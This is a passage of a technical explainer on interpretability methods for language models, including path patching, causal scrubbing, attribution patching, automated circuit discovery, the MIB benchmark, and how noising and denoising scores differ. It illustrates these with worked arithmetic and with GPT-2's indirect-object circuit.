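Across 100,000 prompts, the average logit difference was 3.56, which corresponds to the correct name being about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. Taking the logarithm of the probability ratio avoids the compounding that affected the plain ratios in the gender-bias and agreement studies. A component that only makes names in general more likely does not change the logit difference, because it raises both logits equally.

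Each source prompt used the same template as its base prompt but contained three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". Because no name appears twice, the prompt has no single correct completion. Patching in its activations removes the information needed for the task and leaves the grammar intact.

### Patching one connection

Ordinary activation patching changes a component's output for every later component that reads it. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, changes it only along chosen connections. Consider a network with three components, $a$, $b$ and $c$:

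$$a = x, \qquad b = a + 1, \qquad c = a \times b, \qquad \text{output} = b + c$$

The value of $a$ reaches the output by three routes: through $b$ alone, through $c$ alone, and through $b$ and then $c$. To measure only the direct connection from $a$ to $c$, with a base input of 1 and a source input of 2:

1. Run the network on both inputs and store all the values.
2. Run the base input with $a$ set to its source value and $b$ held at its base value, and record what $c$ computes.
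3. Run the base input again with only $c$ set to the recorded value.

| Run | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input, 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Source input, 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Base, $a$ copied in the ordinary way | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Step 2: $a$ copied, $b$ held | 2 | 2 | 4 | not used |
| Step 3: $c$ set to 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Copying $a$ in the ordinary way raises the output by 5, and the direct connection to $c$ accounts for 2 of that. The third step matters more in a real network, where the sender may also affect the output directly and components after the receiver must be updated when the receiver changes.

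In GPT-2, the sender is an attention head, and the receiver is either the final residual stream or a later head's query, key or value input. Comparing the query with the keys determines where the head attends, and the values hold the information it collects. Step 2 holds every other head at its base value but recomputes the feed-forward blocks. A "direct" connection between two heads can therefore run through feed-forward blocks, so this form of path patching does not separate out the blocks' contribution.

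Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths from input to output. They rewrite the network so that each path has its own copy of the input. For the three-component network this gives:

$$\text{output} = (x_1 + 1) + x_2\,(x_3 + 1)$$

Here $x_1$ feeds the route through $b$ alone, $x_2$ the route through $c$ alone, and $x_3$ the route through both. Changing only $x_2$ from 1 to 2 gives 6, as before, and changing only $x_1$ or only $x_3$ gives 5. These effects of 2, 1 and 1 sum to 4, but the total effect is 5. The remaining 1 appears only when both inputs to $c$ change together, because $c$ multiplies them.

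A transformer has too many paths to test each one separately. At each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of 12 heads or skip them, then go through the feed-forward block or skip it. This gives $26^{12}$ paths, or about $10^{17}$, even without counting token positions. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore test a set of paths at once. They feed the source input to every path that is unimportant under a hypothesis, keep the base input on the others, and measure how much the output changes.

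### Path-specific effects

Pearl's 2001 paper also defined path-specific effects, which Vig and colleagues later suggested as the next step. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that the output of their patched network is exactly the deterministic form of Pearl's path-specific effect.

In medicine, such effects are often impossible to measure. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) described an obstacle called a recanting witness, a variable that lies both on the path of interest and on a route around it. In the example, $b$ is a recanting witness for the route through $b$ and $c$. To isolate that route, $c$ must receive $b = 3$ while the output receives $b = 2$. A patient cannot have two blood pressures at once, but a researcher can give two parts of a network different values of the same activation.

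This structure occurs throughout transformers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that the residual stream carries information from earlier components past whatever activation a researcher patches. Path patching can handle this because it controls each connection separately, but the researcher must specify which routes to change.

### Searching backwards from the output

Wang and colleagues first measured the direct effect of each of the 144 heads on the final residual stream at the last token. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head) sharply lowered the logit difference. These name-mover heads attend to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59 and copy the name they attend to. When Wang and colleagues applied these heads' weights to the activations of various names, the input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for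 an average head. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 instead lower the score of the name they attend to.

Wang and colleagues then traced the circuit back a step, using the name movers' queries as the receivers. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 had large effects through this route. Patching them made the name movers attend less to "Mary" and more to the first "John". They call these S-inhibition heads because the heads normally suppress attention to the subject.

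The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", so Wang and colleagues next chose as receivers the values these heads read there. Two of the heads that mattered attend from the second "John" to the first. Two others attend to the word just after the first "John", as induction heads do. If "A B" occurred earlier and "A" occurs again, an induction head attends to the position after the first "A" and helps to predict "B". It relies on a previous-token head, which records at each position which token came before it. Wang and colleagues found two previous-token heads by patching the induction heads' keys.

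| Type of head | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | mark the word after the first "John" as following "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | find the first "John" from the second |
| Induction | 4 | find the word after the first "John" from the second |
| S-inhibition | 4 | turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name-mover | 3 | copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name-mover | 2 | lower the score of the name they attend to |
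| Backup name-mover | 8 | copy the name if the name movers are missing |

They also examined what the S-inhibition heads pass on. Patching these heads from specially altered sentences, they separated a signal about which name is repeated from a signal about where it first appeared. A simple formula fits the resulting logit differences with an average error of 7% of the original difference:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

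$S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 when the position signal is correct and −1 when it points to the other name. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the correct name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the other name. Reversing the position signal while keeping the name signal intact changed the measured difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so GPT-2 then gave "John" the higher score. This result is stronger evidence about the mechanism than a ranking of heads, because it shows what information passes along a connection as well as where the connection is.

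### Backup heads and missing parts

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Repeating the path-patching search revealed eight backup name movers that had taken over. Four of these closely resemble the ordinary name movers, while the rest have more varied attention patterns. Wang and colleagues suggest that dropout caused this redundancy, since it disables random parts of a network during training, but they did not test the idea. A search that patches one head at a time can easily miss such backups, because they have little effect while the name movers are working.

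To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over source prompts built from the same template. The circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup and negative heads, came closer, within about 0.1. Faithfulness, which measures how closely a circuit's performance matches the full model's, is therefore a poor test of whether a circuit is complete.

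For a stricter test, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the results. These agreed for random sets of heads and for whole types of head, but a greedy search found sets for which they differed by as much as 3.09. The 26 heads are therefore an incomplete account even of attention, and the circuit does not explain the feed-forward blocks. GPT-2 still did well with any one block after the first removed, but failed with all of them removed.

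The explanation did make a useful prediction. If GPT-2 picks out "John" because the name is repeated, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause raised the share of prompts on which GPT-2 ranked the wrong name higher from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the share was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

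### Testing an explanation path by path

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used their version of path patching to test the standard explanation of induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model. The explanation says that an induction head's query and values depend directly on the tokens at their positions, while its keys depend on the previous-token head. They scored the explanation on a scale where 100% means matching the original model's prediction error on every example, and 0% means doing no better than a hypothesis that the induction heads do not matter.

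The standard explanation was not wrong about what induction heads do, but it captured only 28.2% of their effect on ordinary text. Adding paths through other first-layer heads at the same positions raised the figure to 48.6%, and letting the heads match several recent tokens instead of one raised it to 55.2%. The remaining errors suggested that one of the induction heads also raised the probability of words that had appeared earlier, regardless of what came before them. Adding paths for this behaviour brought the figure to 73.5%.

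They also compared path patching with the noise used in causal tracing. GPT-2 small continued prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-" with a number 88.1% of the time. Adding noise at the number lowered this to 82.5% when the noise reached the output only through head 5.6, but patching that head from a prompt with a different number left it at 88.0%. Head 5.6 probably helps GPT-2 recognise that the prompt contains a number, and has little to do with which number it is. Noise disrupts both kinds of information, while a well-chosen source prompt can change only which number appears.

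This version of path patching tests whether a set of paths is sufficient. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a network that decides by majority vote among identical components. Any majority of the components would pass, even though the network uses all of them.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, describes a test for a more detailed hypothesis, one that also specifies what each component represents. If the hypothesis is right, two kinds of replacement should leave the network's average performance unchanged:

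- An activation that represents a variable can come from any input on which that variable has the same value.
- An activation that the hypothesis calls unimportant can come from any input in the dataset.

The algorithm works backwards from the output and, in a single run, makes random replacements of both kinds wherever the hypothesis permits them. Path patching is a simpler case that does not specify what the important components represent and needs only two inputs per run.

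The two small adding networks from earlier illustrate the test. Suppose the hypothesis is that pair-sum represents $i+j$, last represents $k$, and total is unimportant. For the base input (1, 2, 3), pair-sum can come from (2, 1, 8), where it is also 3, and last from (7, 7, 3). Total can come from any input, such as (4, 5, 6), where it is 15. The network with output weights 1, 0 and 1 still returns 6. The network with weights 0, 1 and 0 returns 15, so the hypothesis fails for that network.

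An interchange intervention would instead copy pair-sum from an input where it differs, such as (4, 5, 6), and the predicted answer would change to 12. Geiger and colleagues describe causal scrubbing's replacements as interchange interventions in which the base and source inputs agree on the variable. As in the MoNLI study, a component with no effect on the output would pass such swaps, but causal scrubbing also randomises everything outside the hypothesis. If the hypothesis assigns a variable to such a component, the component that actually carries the variable receives random values and performance drops.

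Causal scrubbing still accepts some false hypotheses. A hypothesis that lists an idle component as important, along with the components that matter, can pass because the extra component only reduces the number of permitted replacements. The test also can't distinguish a component that stores $i+j$ from one that stores $-(i+j)$, since both group the inputs in the same way. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) accordingly ranks causal scrubbing as more permissive than full causal abstraction.

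Causal scrubbing can be hard to pass in practice. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes circuits in models trained to have few connections, which should make the circuits unusually easy to explain. Even these circuits did not fully pass, so the paper relied on a more lenient test that replaces activations outside the circuit with their averages.

Redwood Research argues that resampling tests what researchers usually mean when they call a component unimportant, which is that it carries no information relevant to the task, not that the network would work if its output were zero. Unlike a zero or an average, an activation from another input keeps the component's values in their usual range while removing their connection to the correct answer. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) calls this replacement resample ablation and notes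 that causal scrubbing applies it to the circuit as well as to everything outside it.

### Attribution patching

All of these methods need a separate run for each patch or combination of patches. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching* (2023), proposed estimating the effects from gradients instead. Let $m$ be the output measure, such as the logit difference, and $h_b$ and $h_s$ an activation's values in the base and source runs. The effect of copying $h_s$ into the base run is approximately:

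$$\Delta m \approx (h_s - h_b) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial h}\right|_{h = h_b}$$

Attribution patching needs one forward run on each input to get every $h_b$ and $h_s$, and one backward pass through the base run to get every gradient. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so patching each one separately at every position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 runs. Nanda estimates that attribution patching does this about 30,000 times faster.

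The approximation treats the network as linear around the base run. In the three-component network, the gradient of the output with respect to $a$ is 4 at the base input, so the estimated effect of raising $a$ from 1 to 2 is 4. The true effect is 5. The estimate equals the sum of the three separate path effects and omits their interaction.

A threshold can cause a much larger error. If the output is $\max(h-2, 0)$ and a patch raises $h$ from 1 to 4, the true effect is 2. But the gradient at 1 is zero, so attribution patching estimates an effect of zero. Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the two values. With five evenly spaced points (1.3, 1.9, 2.5, 3.1 and 3.7), the average gradient is 0.6 and the estimate is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8.

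Nanda found the approximation decent for small activations, such as a single head's output, but poor for whole residual-stream vectors, and therefore recommends using attribution patching to generate hypotheses that researchers can then check with real patches. False negatives like the one above are worse than false positives for this purpose, because researchers will rule out an unimportant component with a real patch but won't test a component that the first search missed.

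### Automated circuit search

Wang and colleagues chose each step of their search by hand. Conmy and colleagues (2023) automated the process in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts at the output and works backwards through the network's connections. For each one, it patches in the value from a source run and measures how much the model's predictions change. If the change is below a chosen threshold, the connection stays patched for the rest of the search. The connections that remain unpatched form the circuit.

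ACDC needs a separate run for every connection, which is slow in a large model. The order of the search can also change which circuit it finds. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, patching the first has no effect, so ACDC discards it. It then keeps the second, because the answer now depends on it. The resulting circuit is faithful but incomplete, like the 13-head circuit for the indirect-object task.

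Edge attribution patching, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) credits to Syed and colleagues, avoids that computation by applying Nanda's approximation to connections. It scores all the connections at once, and the researcher keeps the highest-scoring ones. Hanna and colleagues later added integrated gradients to the method.

### The MIB benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) gives researchers a common test for the many methods available, with two separate tracks. The circuit track tests whether a method can find the connections a model needs for a task, and the causal-variable track tests whether it can find where a model represents a particular variable. The tasks include identifying indirect objects, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and the models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B.

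In the circuit track, the evaluation patches everything outside a circuit $C$ with values from a source run and measures the logit difference $m(C)$. With $m(N)$ for the full model and $m(\emptyset)$ for a model with everything patched, faithfulness is:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

MIB computes this for circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the connections and summarises the resulting curve with two scores. CPR is the area under the curve, so it increases the more strongly a circuit favours the correct answer, even beyond the full model's level. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, so any departure from the full model raises it, and the best possible score is zero.

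The table gives CMD for several methods. The last column shows how often each method ranks a connection in a known circuit above one outside it, using a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain that circuit. Higher is better, and guessing gives about 0.5.

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 | Indirect object, Qwen 2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 | Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 | Known circuit |
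|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | 0.28 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| With integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| With integrated gradients over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

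Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients over inputs did best on average across both scores. Exact patching often did worse than its approximations, and on the known circuit it did worse than random. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because they ran it on fewer examples. They add that exact patching, like attribution patching, scores each connection separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many together. The approximations share this second limitation, so it can't explain why they did better.

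Small differences in CMD are hard to interpret because the score gives little weight to small circuits. Circuits with up to 1% of the connections account for only 1% of the area. A method whose circuits recovered nothing until they contained more than half the connections would score about 0.75, like the random circuits. A gap between 0.01 and 0.03 could come entirely from circuits with less than 3% of the connections, which researchers would most like to find.

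### Locating variables

The causal-variable track uses interchange intervention accuracy. For addition, the hypothesis is that the model stores whether to carry a one. Suppose the base input is 17 + 25 and the source input is 30 + 47. The source has no carry, so copying this variable into the base run should change the answer from 42 to 32.

The table shows the average percentage of correct predictions across layers, with the best layer in parentheses. "Answer position" is the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. Sparse autoencoders are networks that express an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set.

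| What the patch replaces | Answer position, Gemma 2 | Carry, Llama 3.1 | Carry, Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions found by distributed alignment search (DAS) | 77 (93) | 54 (65) | 31 (35) |
| Selected neurons | 63 (84) | 47 (58) | 33 (43) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 51 (65) | 38 (55) | 32 (44) |
| The whole vector | 44 (77) | 35 (45) | 29 (35) |

DAS performed best overall, and autoencoder features were no better than ordinary neurons. On the carry variable in Gemma 2, however, every method scored low and DAS had no advantage. Gemma 2 splits numbers into single digits, so the hypothesis may fit it less well. Differences of about a point mean little, because the benchmark reports single training runs. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), which compares another method with DAS on these tasks, three repeats of one experiment varied by about 0.9 points.

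### Later standings

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an open competition on MIB. In the circuit track, averaging several attribution methods gave the best CPR scores, including 2.43 for GPT-2 on the indirect object task, compared with 1.85 for integrated gradients over inputs. Another team did well on CMD by discarding connections whose effects changed sign between samples of the data.

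Arad and colleagues found no clear winner. They describe all the entries as comparable to or better than the strongest baselines, which is too generous, because two entries did much worse than a baseline on some tasks. The team with strong CMD scores had a CMD of 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, compared with 0.09 for plain edge attribution patching. A third team's method, which scores whole paths instead of connections, had a CMD of 0.57 on indirect objects in Qwen 2.5, compared with 0.01 for the best baseline.

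In the causal-variable track, one team added non-linear functions to DAS. One task involves changing a single attribute of a city, such as its country, without changing the others. On this task, the change to DAS raised the average accuracy for country in Llama 3.1 from 58% to 70%. It hardly helped elsewhere. For example, accuracy on the carry variable was 53%, compared with 54% for ordinary DAS. Arad and colleagues call for more controls because non-linear alignments are so flexible.

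The ranking of circuit methods still depends heavily on which metric is used. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares two methods, JunTALearner and MAttr, on twelve combinations of model and task from MIB. MAttr has the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits favour the correct answer more strongly than the full model does. CMD penalises this difference, and on that metric, where lower is better, JunTALearner averages about 0.24 and MAttr about 0.92. JunTALearner, which accounts for interactions between components, also outperforms exact patching of one component at a time on a combined measure of faithfulness across circuit sizes.

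## What a patch measures

Most circuit studies use noising, which copies activations from a corrupted prompt into a run on a clean prompt to find patches that break the answer. Causal tracing uses denoising, which copies clean activations into a corrupted run to find patches that restore the answer. A component can get the highest possible score on one procedure and zero on the other, even though the two look symmetrical.

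### Four runs

For one component and one pair of prompts there are four possible runs, because the input can be clean or corrupted and so can the component's activation. Let $z$ be the component and $Y$ the output measure, such as a logit difference. Each procedure compares two of the four runs:

$$\text{denoising} = Y_{\text{corr},\,z(\text{clean})} - Y_{\text{corr}}, \qquad \text{noising} = Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{clean},\,z(\text{corr})}$$

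Suppose that the output is 3 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and that information can reach the output by two routes, one through the component and one around it. The results of the mixed runs then depend on how the network combines the routes:

| Input | Component | Either route suffices | Both routes needed | Routes add up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| corrupted | clean | 3 | 0 | 1 |
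| clean | corrupted | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| corrupted | corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Denoising score** | | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **Noising score** | | 0 | 3 | 1 |

If either route is enough to produce the answer, patching a clean component into the corrupted run restores the answer fully, so denoising gives 3. Noising gives 0, because the other route still produces the answer. If both routes are necessary, denoising gives 0, because the other route is still corrupted, and noising gives 3, because corrupting one route is enough to destroy the answer. The two scores are equal when the routes' effects add.

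The gap between the two scores is the interaction:

$$\text{INT} = \text{noising} - \text{denoising} = Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{clean},\,z(\text{corr})} - Y_{\text{corr},\,z(\text{clean})} + Y_{\text{corr}}$$

The interaction between the two routes equals 3 − 3 − 3 + 0 = −3 when either route alone is enough, 3 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 3 when both are needed, and 3 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 0 when their effects are additive. Epidemiologists use the same four terms, and *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* calls the result the mediated interaction effect.

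The direct effect changes the input but leaves the component corrupted, so it equals $Y_{\text{clean},\,z(\text{corr})} - Y_{\text{corr}}$. The three parts always sum to the total effect:

$$\text{total} = \text{denoising} + \text{direct} + \text{INT}$$

For the three columns, this gives 3 + 3 − 3, 0 + 0 + 3 and 1 + 2 + 0, all equal to 3. Pearl's patient, who recovers only when given both the drug and aspirin, is an example of the middle column.

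### Sufficient and necessary

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes denoising as a test of whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising as a test of whether the activation is necessary to maintain that behaviour. The paper illustrates the difference with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron raises the score of "Prize" when both words are present there.

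If the corrupted prompts consist of random words, noising identifies the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head's output leaves the embedding of "Peace" corrupted. Restoring the neuron is enough because its clean value, like a restored state in causal tracing, already contains the results of everything before it.

An activation that is sufficient in a corrupted run is sufficient only in combination with whatever the two prompts have in common. If an activation fails the test of necessity, it may still contribute to the output in ordinary runs, because a backup component can compensate when the activation is patched.

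*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls the three ways of combining routes OR, AND and ADDER gates. Most automated circuit searches use noising, so they find all of an AND or ADDER gate but not all of an OR gate. A step-by-step search such as ACDC keeps part of an OR gate, and a gradient method that scores every connection separately can miss the whole gate. Chen and colleagues propose running both a noising and a denoising search. They classify connections that only noising finds as parts of AND gates, those that only denoising finds as parts of OR gates, and those that both find as parts of ADDER gates.

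Real components rarely behave exactly like one gate. Heimersheim and Nanda mention a study in which backup components made up for about 70% of a lost contribution. At that rate, a head that normally adds 1.0 to the logit difference would have a noising score of only 0.3.

### Two meanings of "natural"

If the corrupted prompt is the baseline, denoising computes Pearl's natural indirect effect. But Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this quantity the pure indirect effect and reserve "natural indirect effect" for the noising score. Another paper, *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, avoids the clash by putting both words in the name:

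| Source of the name | Denoising score | Noising score |
|---|---|---|
| Robins and Greenland | pure indirect effect | total indirect effect |
| Pearl | natural indirect effect | – |
| Vaidyanathan and colleagues | pure indirect effect | natural indirect effect |
| *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* | pure natural indirect effect | total natural indirect effect |

Whether a patch is called denoising or noising also depends on which prompt the researcher labels clean, and swapping the labels reverses the sign of the effect. In the gender-bias study, neither "nurse" nor "man" is a corrupted version of the other, so the choice is arbitrary. The choice matters more in the indirect-object task when the corrupted prompt contains three unrelated names, because that prompt has no correct answer.

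### How often the scores disagree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues computed both scores for every attention head in several models, then compared the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means that the rankings are identical. These are the results for GPT-2 small:

| Task | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.996 |
| Indirect object, with the two names exchanged | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | 0.603 |
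| Greater-than | 0.513 |
| Indirect object, with three unrelated names | 0.509 |

In the greater-than task, the model completes a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. For larger models, the correlation fell to 0.15 on the indirect-object task (GPT-2 medium) and 0.10 on greater-than (GPT-2 XL). These figures include every head, and most heads have very little effect, so some of the disagreement is probably about how to rank heads that don't matter. But the scores of individual heads show that some of the disagreement is real.

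Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a limit on the size of the interaction:

$$|\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_z\| \times \|\delta_B\| \times (\text{maximum curvature})$$

Here $\delta_z$ is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses the component. The curvature measures how far the rest of the network is from linear in the region between the runs. If the later layers are linear there, the interaction is zero.

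Closely matched prompts help because they make the interaction a smaller share of the total effect. Suppose a network multiplies the component's value by the bypass's value. The component's value is 1 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean run, and the bypass's value is 1 and 2. The output is 6 when both values are clean, 3 when only the component's is, 2 when only the bypass's is, and 1 when neither is. The interaction is therefore 6 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 2, which is 40% of the total effect of 5. If both changes are ten times smaller, the clean values are 1.2 and 1.1, the total effect is 0.32, and the interaction is 0.02, or about 6% of the total. The share falls because the interaction is proportional to the product of the two changes, while each separate effect is proportional to only one of them.

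This is why Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the additive head effects in the gender-bias study to closely matched prompts. The explanation is plausible, but similar wording is not a guarantee. Their own gender-bias test gave a correlation of only 0.603, and the corrupted greater-than prompts replace only the last two digits of the first year with "01". The result depends on how far the activations move and how nonlinear the later layers are, and neither can be read from the text of the prompts.

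The interaction is also unusually small in some of the models used to test circuit methods. Tracr compiles a program into the weights of a transformer, so the transformer's true circuit is known in advance. In 99 of 129 Tracr programs, the interaction was practically zero for every component. A method that does well on such models could still fail on a language model.

### Scores for the indirect-object heads

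The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small is a useful test, because Wang and colleagues had worked out the roles of its heads by other means. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of prompts, with three unrelated names in each corrupted prompt. Effects are in units of the logit difference, and ranks are out of 144 heads:

| Head | Role | Denoising (rank) | Interaction | Noising (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
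| 9.9 | name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| 9.6 | name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| 10.10 | backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | −0.368 | 0.113 (20) |
| 9.0 | backup name mover | 0.076 (12) | −0.100 | −0.024 (128) |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| 5.5 | induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
| 4.11 | previous-token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 | 0.451 (7) |
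| 10.7 | negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

Head 9.6 ranks second among all of GPT-2's heads on denoising, but a researcher who relied on noising alone would conclude that it makes the model worse at the task. The four backup heads that behave most like name movers rank between 4th and 12th on denoising, but between 15th and 128th on noising.

Corrupting the name movers first made almost no difference to the noising scores of three of these four backup heads (10.10, 10.1 and 9.0). If the scores were low because the name movers were already doing these heads' job, they should have risen. The scores of some other backup heads did rise, from 0.05 to 0.31 for head 10.2 and from −0.36 to 0.24 for head 11.2. A negative interaction therefore shows that a head contributes less when the rest of the network is clean, but it doesn't identify what makes up for the head.

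The negative name mover 10.7 provides part of the compensation for the name movers. Its noising score changes from −1.25 to 0.27 when all three name movers are corrupted, so it then supports the answer instead of opposing it.

Switching to denoising would remove the interaction but create different errors. Noising ranks all nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads in its top 26, while denoising ranks only one of them that high. Denoising misses most of these heads because they help GPT-2 turn its attention away from the repeated name, and the corrupted prompt, about Alice, Bob and Carol, has no repeated name. That prompt doesn't contain "Mary" either, so redirecting attention within it cannot help a name mover copy "Mary".

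Exchanging the two names instead makes the interaction small, and the two rankings nearly agree. But noising would then leave all four induction heads out of the top 26. The prompts that reveal these heads also produce a large interaction, so a smaller interaction does not always mean a better experiment.

### Patching several components

When a researcher patches two components $A$ and $B$ together, a further interaction appears between them:

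$$\text{noising}(A, B) = \text{noising}(A) + \text{noising}(B) + \text{xINT}(A, B)$$

Larger groups have a term for every subset of two or more components. The 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit have about 67 million such subsets, so we cannot expect to predict a group's effect from its members' individual scores.

Corrupting the 26 circuit heads in GPT-2 lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and corrupting the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. Corrupting all 144 lowered it by 3.68, which is less than the drop from corrupting the circuit alone and about 2.5 less than the sum of the two separate drops, so the interaction between the two groups is about −2.5. The heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference when the circuit is intact, but lower it, towards the wrong name, when the circuit is corrupted. This complicates the usual measure of faithfulness, in which researchers corrupt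 everything outside a circuit and treat the resulting drop as what the circuit leaves out.

The same reasoning applies to the windows of layers in causal tracing. Zhang and Nanda compared restoring several feed-forward blocks together with restoring each one alone and adding up the effects. On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, the peak from joint restoration was 1.40 times the peak from the summed effects with windows of three layers, 1.75 times with five and 1.59 times with ten. Part of the joint peak therefore comes from interactions between the layers.

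### Choosing the corrupted prompt

A patch can detect only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that process the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation finds components that process the language. They recommend small differences for exploring a network and a broad range of corrupted prompts for checking a finished circuit.

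Random noise is the least specific choice. Zhang and Nanda compared it with word swaps on 145 pairs of factual prompts, using the same GPT-2 XL model and windows of five layers. Noise produced the familiar peak in the feed-forward blocks around layer 16. Swaps such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower" produced no clear peak. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swaps.

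The result does not show that the peak is an artefact. Noise also hides the information that the subject is a landmark, and the middle layers may help restore that information too. Zhang and Nanda do not claim that the noise results are illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J the swaps gave the sharper peak.

Experiments on the indirect-object task gave more direct evidence that noise disturbs the mechanism itself. The experiments corrupted the second "John", either with noise or by replacing it with "Mary". In clean runs, the name movers gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. The swap kept this pattern and only exchanged the names. Noise left the attention divided, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' values then recovered 104% of the lost logit difference after a swap but only 49% after noise. With noise, two of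 the three output measures also showed a clearly negative effect for duplicate-token head 0.10, although this head helps with the task.

Which word is corrupted also matters. Corrupting the second "John" missed most of the name movers, while corrupting the first "John" and "Mary" revealed all three with almost every technique. Zhang and Nanda tested only denoising, so their numbers may not carry over to noising.

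### Choosing the output measure

An increase of 2 in a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 7.4 whatever its starting probability, but the change in probability depends on where it starts. The same increase raises a probability of 0.2% to about 1.5%, and one of 30% to about 76%.

The choice of measure can create an interaction between a component and the rest of the network, even when the network itself is unchanged. Suppose that a model has only two possible answers, and that the logit difference between the correct and incorrect answers is −4 in the corrupted run and 0 in the clean run. The component and the rest of the network each contribute 2 to this increase. Measured in logits, denoising and noising both give the component a score of 2, so there is no interaction. Measured in probability, the correct answer gets 1.8% in the corrupted run, 50% in the clean run and 11.9% in each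 mixed run, where only the component or only the rest of the network is clean. Denoising then gives the component a score of 10.1 percentage points, while noising gives it 38.1.

Probability also shifts the apparent location of a fact. Zhang and Nanda added up the denoising effects of feed-forward blocks at the last token of the subject and divided the sum by the effects at the middle tokens:

| Corruption | Measured by probability | Measured by logit difference |
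|---|---|---|
| Word swaps | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise, the last token matters more when the effect is measured by probability, as in the original causal tracing study, but the middle tokens matter more when it is measured by logit difference. The last token's prominence therefore depends partly on the measure, though these results do not refute its importance.

Probability also cannot fall below zero, so it can hide components that work against the correct answer. After a word swap, GPT-2 gave the original correct name a probability of only 0.03, and no patch could lower this by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as harmful if its effect was below −0.027. The negative name mover 11.10 scored −0.022, so they missed it with probability but found it with the logit difference. When they replaced all the names, the starting probability was 0.0005, and they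 could not detect either negative head with probability.

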